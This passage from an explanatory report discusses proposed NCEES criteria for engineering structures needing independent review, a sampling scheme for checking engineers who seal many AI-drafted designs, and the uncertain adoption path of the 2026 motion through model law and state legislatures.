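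The earthquake criterion, by contrast, is too broad if read literally. It would include small houses across much of California, where requiring a second engineer would add a lot of cost for little benefit. The wind criterion is hard to apply because it refers to wind speeds with about a 3% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and every site has such a speed. The task force probably meant buildings that must be designed for rarer storms than usual.

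The thresholds also depend only on the building, so they ignore how the design was made. The overloaded file room in Austin would get no second review even if its engineer had sealed 899 other AI-drafted designs that year. Reviewers could check every significant structure and a random sample of everything else, with a larger sample for engineers who seal unusually many designs. If they checked 2% of the remaining designs, an engineer who sealed 900 small ones a year could expect about 18 reviews, which would take 720 hours at 40 hours each. Few of the owners would have to wait, and the results would show how good the engineer's ordinary work was.

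It is unconfirmed whether NCEES adopted the definition. Its board endorsed the motion and placed it on the consent agenda, where delegates approve uncontroversial items together. Approval seems likely, because delegates at the 2024 meeting adopted everything on that agenda except three items they had set aside to consider separately (NCEES, 2024). But the council's public notice about the meeting reports only the elections (NCEES, 2026).

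Earlier attempts at similar rules failed. A 2015 motion on thresholds for structural practice lost by a single vote, without debate (Barter, *NCEES Votes on Structural Licensure and Engineering Education*). At another annual meeting, delegates voted 51.5 to 12.5 against a change that NSPE said could encourage more states to create separate structural licences.

Even if the 2026 motion passed, it only instructed a committee to put the definition into the model law. Delegates gave the same committee a similar instruction about engineering degrees in 2024 and had to vote on the resulting text in 2025, according to NCEES (2025), so a vote on the definition would probably come in 2027. Each state would then decide whether to adopt it, and a state that wanted to use the definition for independent review would have to write that requirement itself. States can also act without waiting for the model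 law. Washington updated its definition of significant structures in 2026, according to Harbor Compliance's *Washington Engineering Law Update (HB 2229)*.
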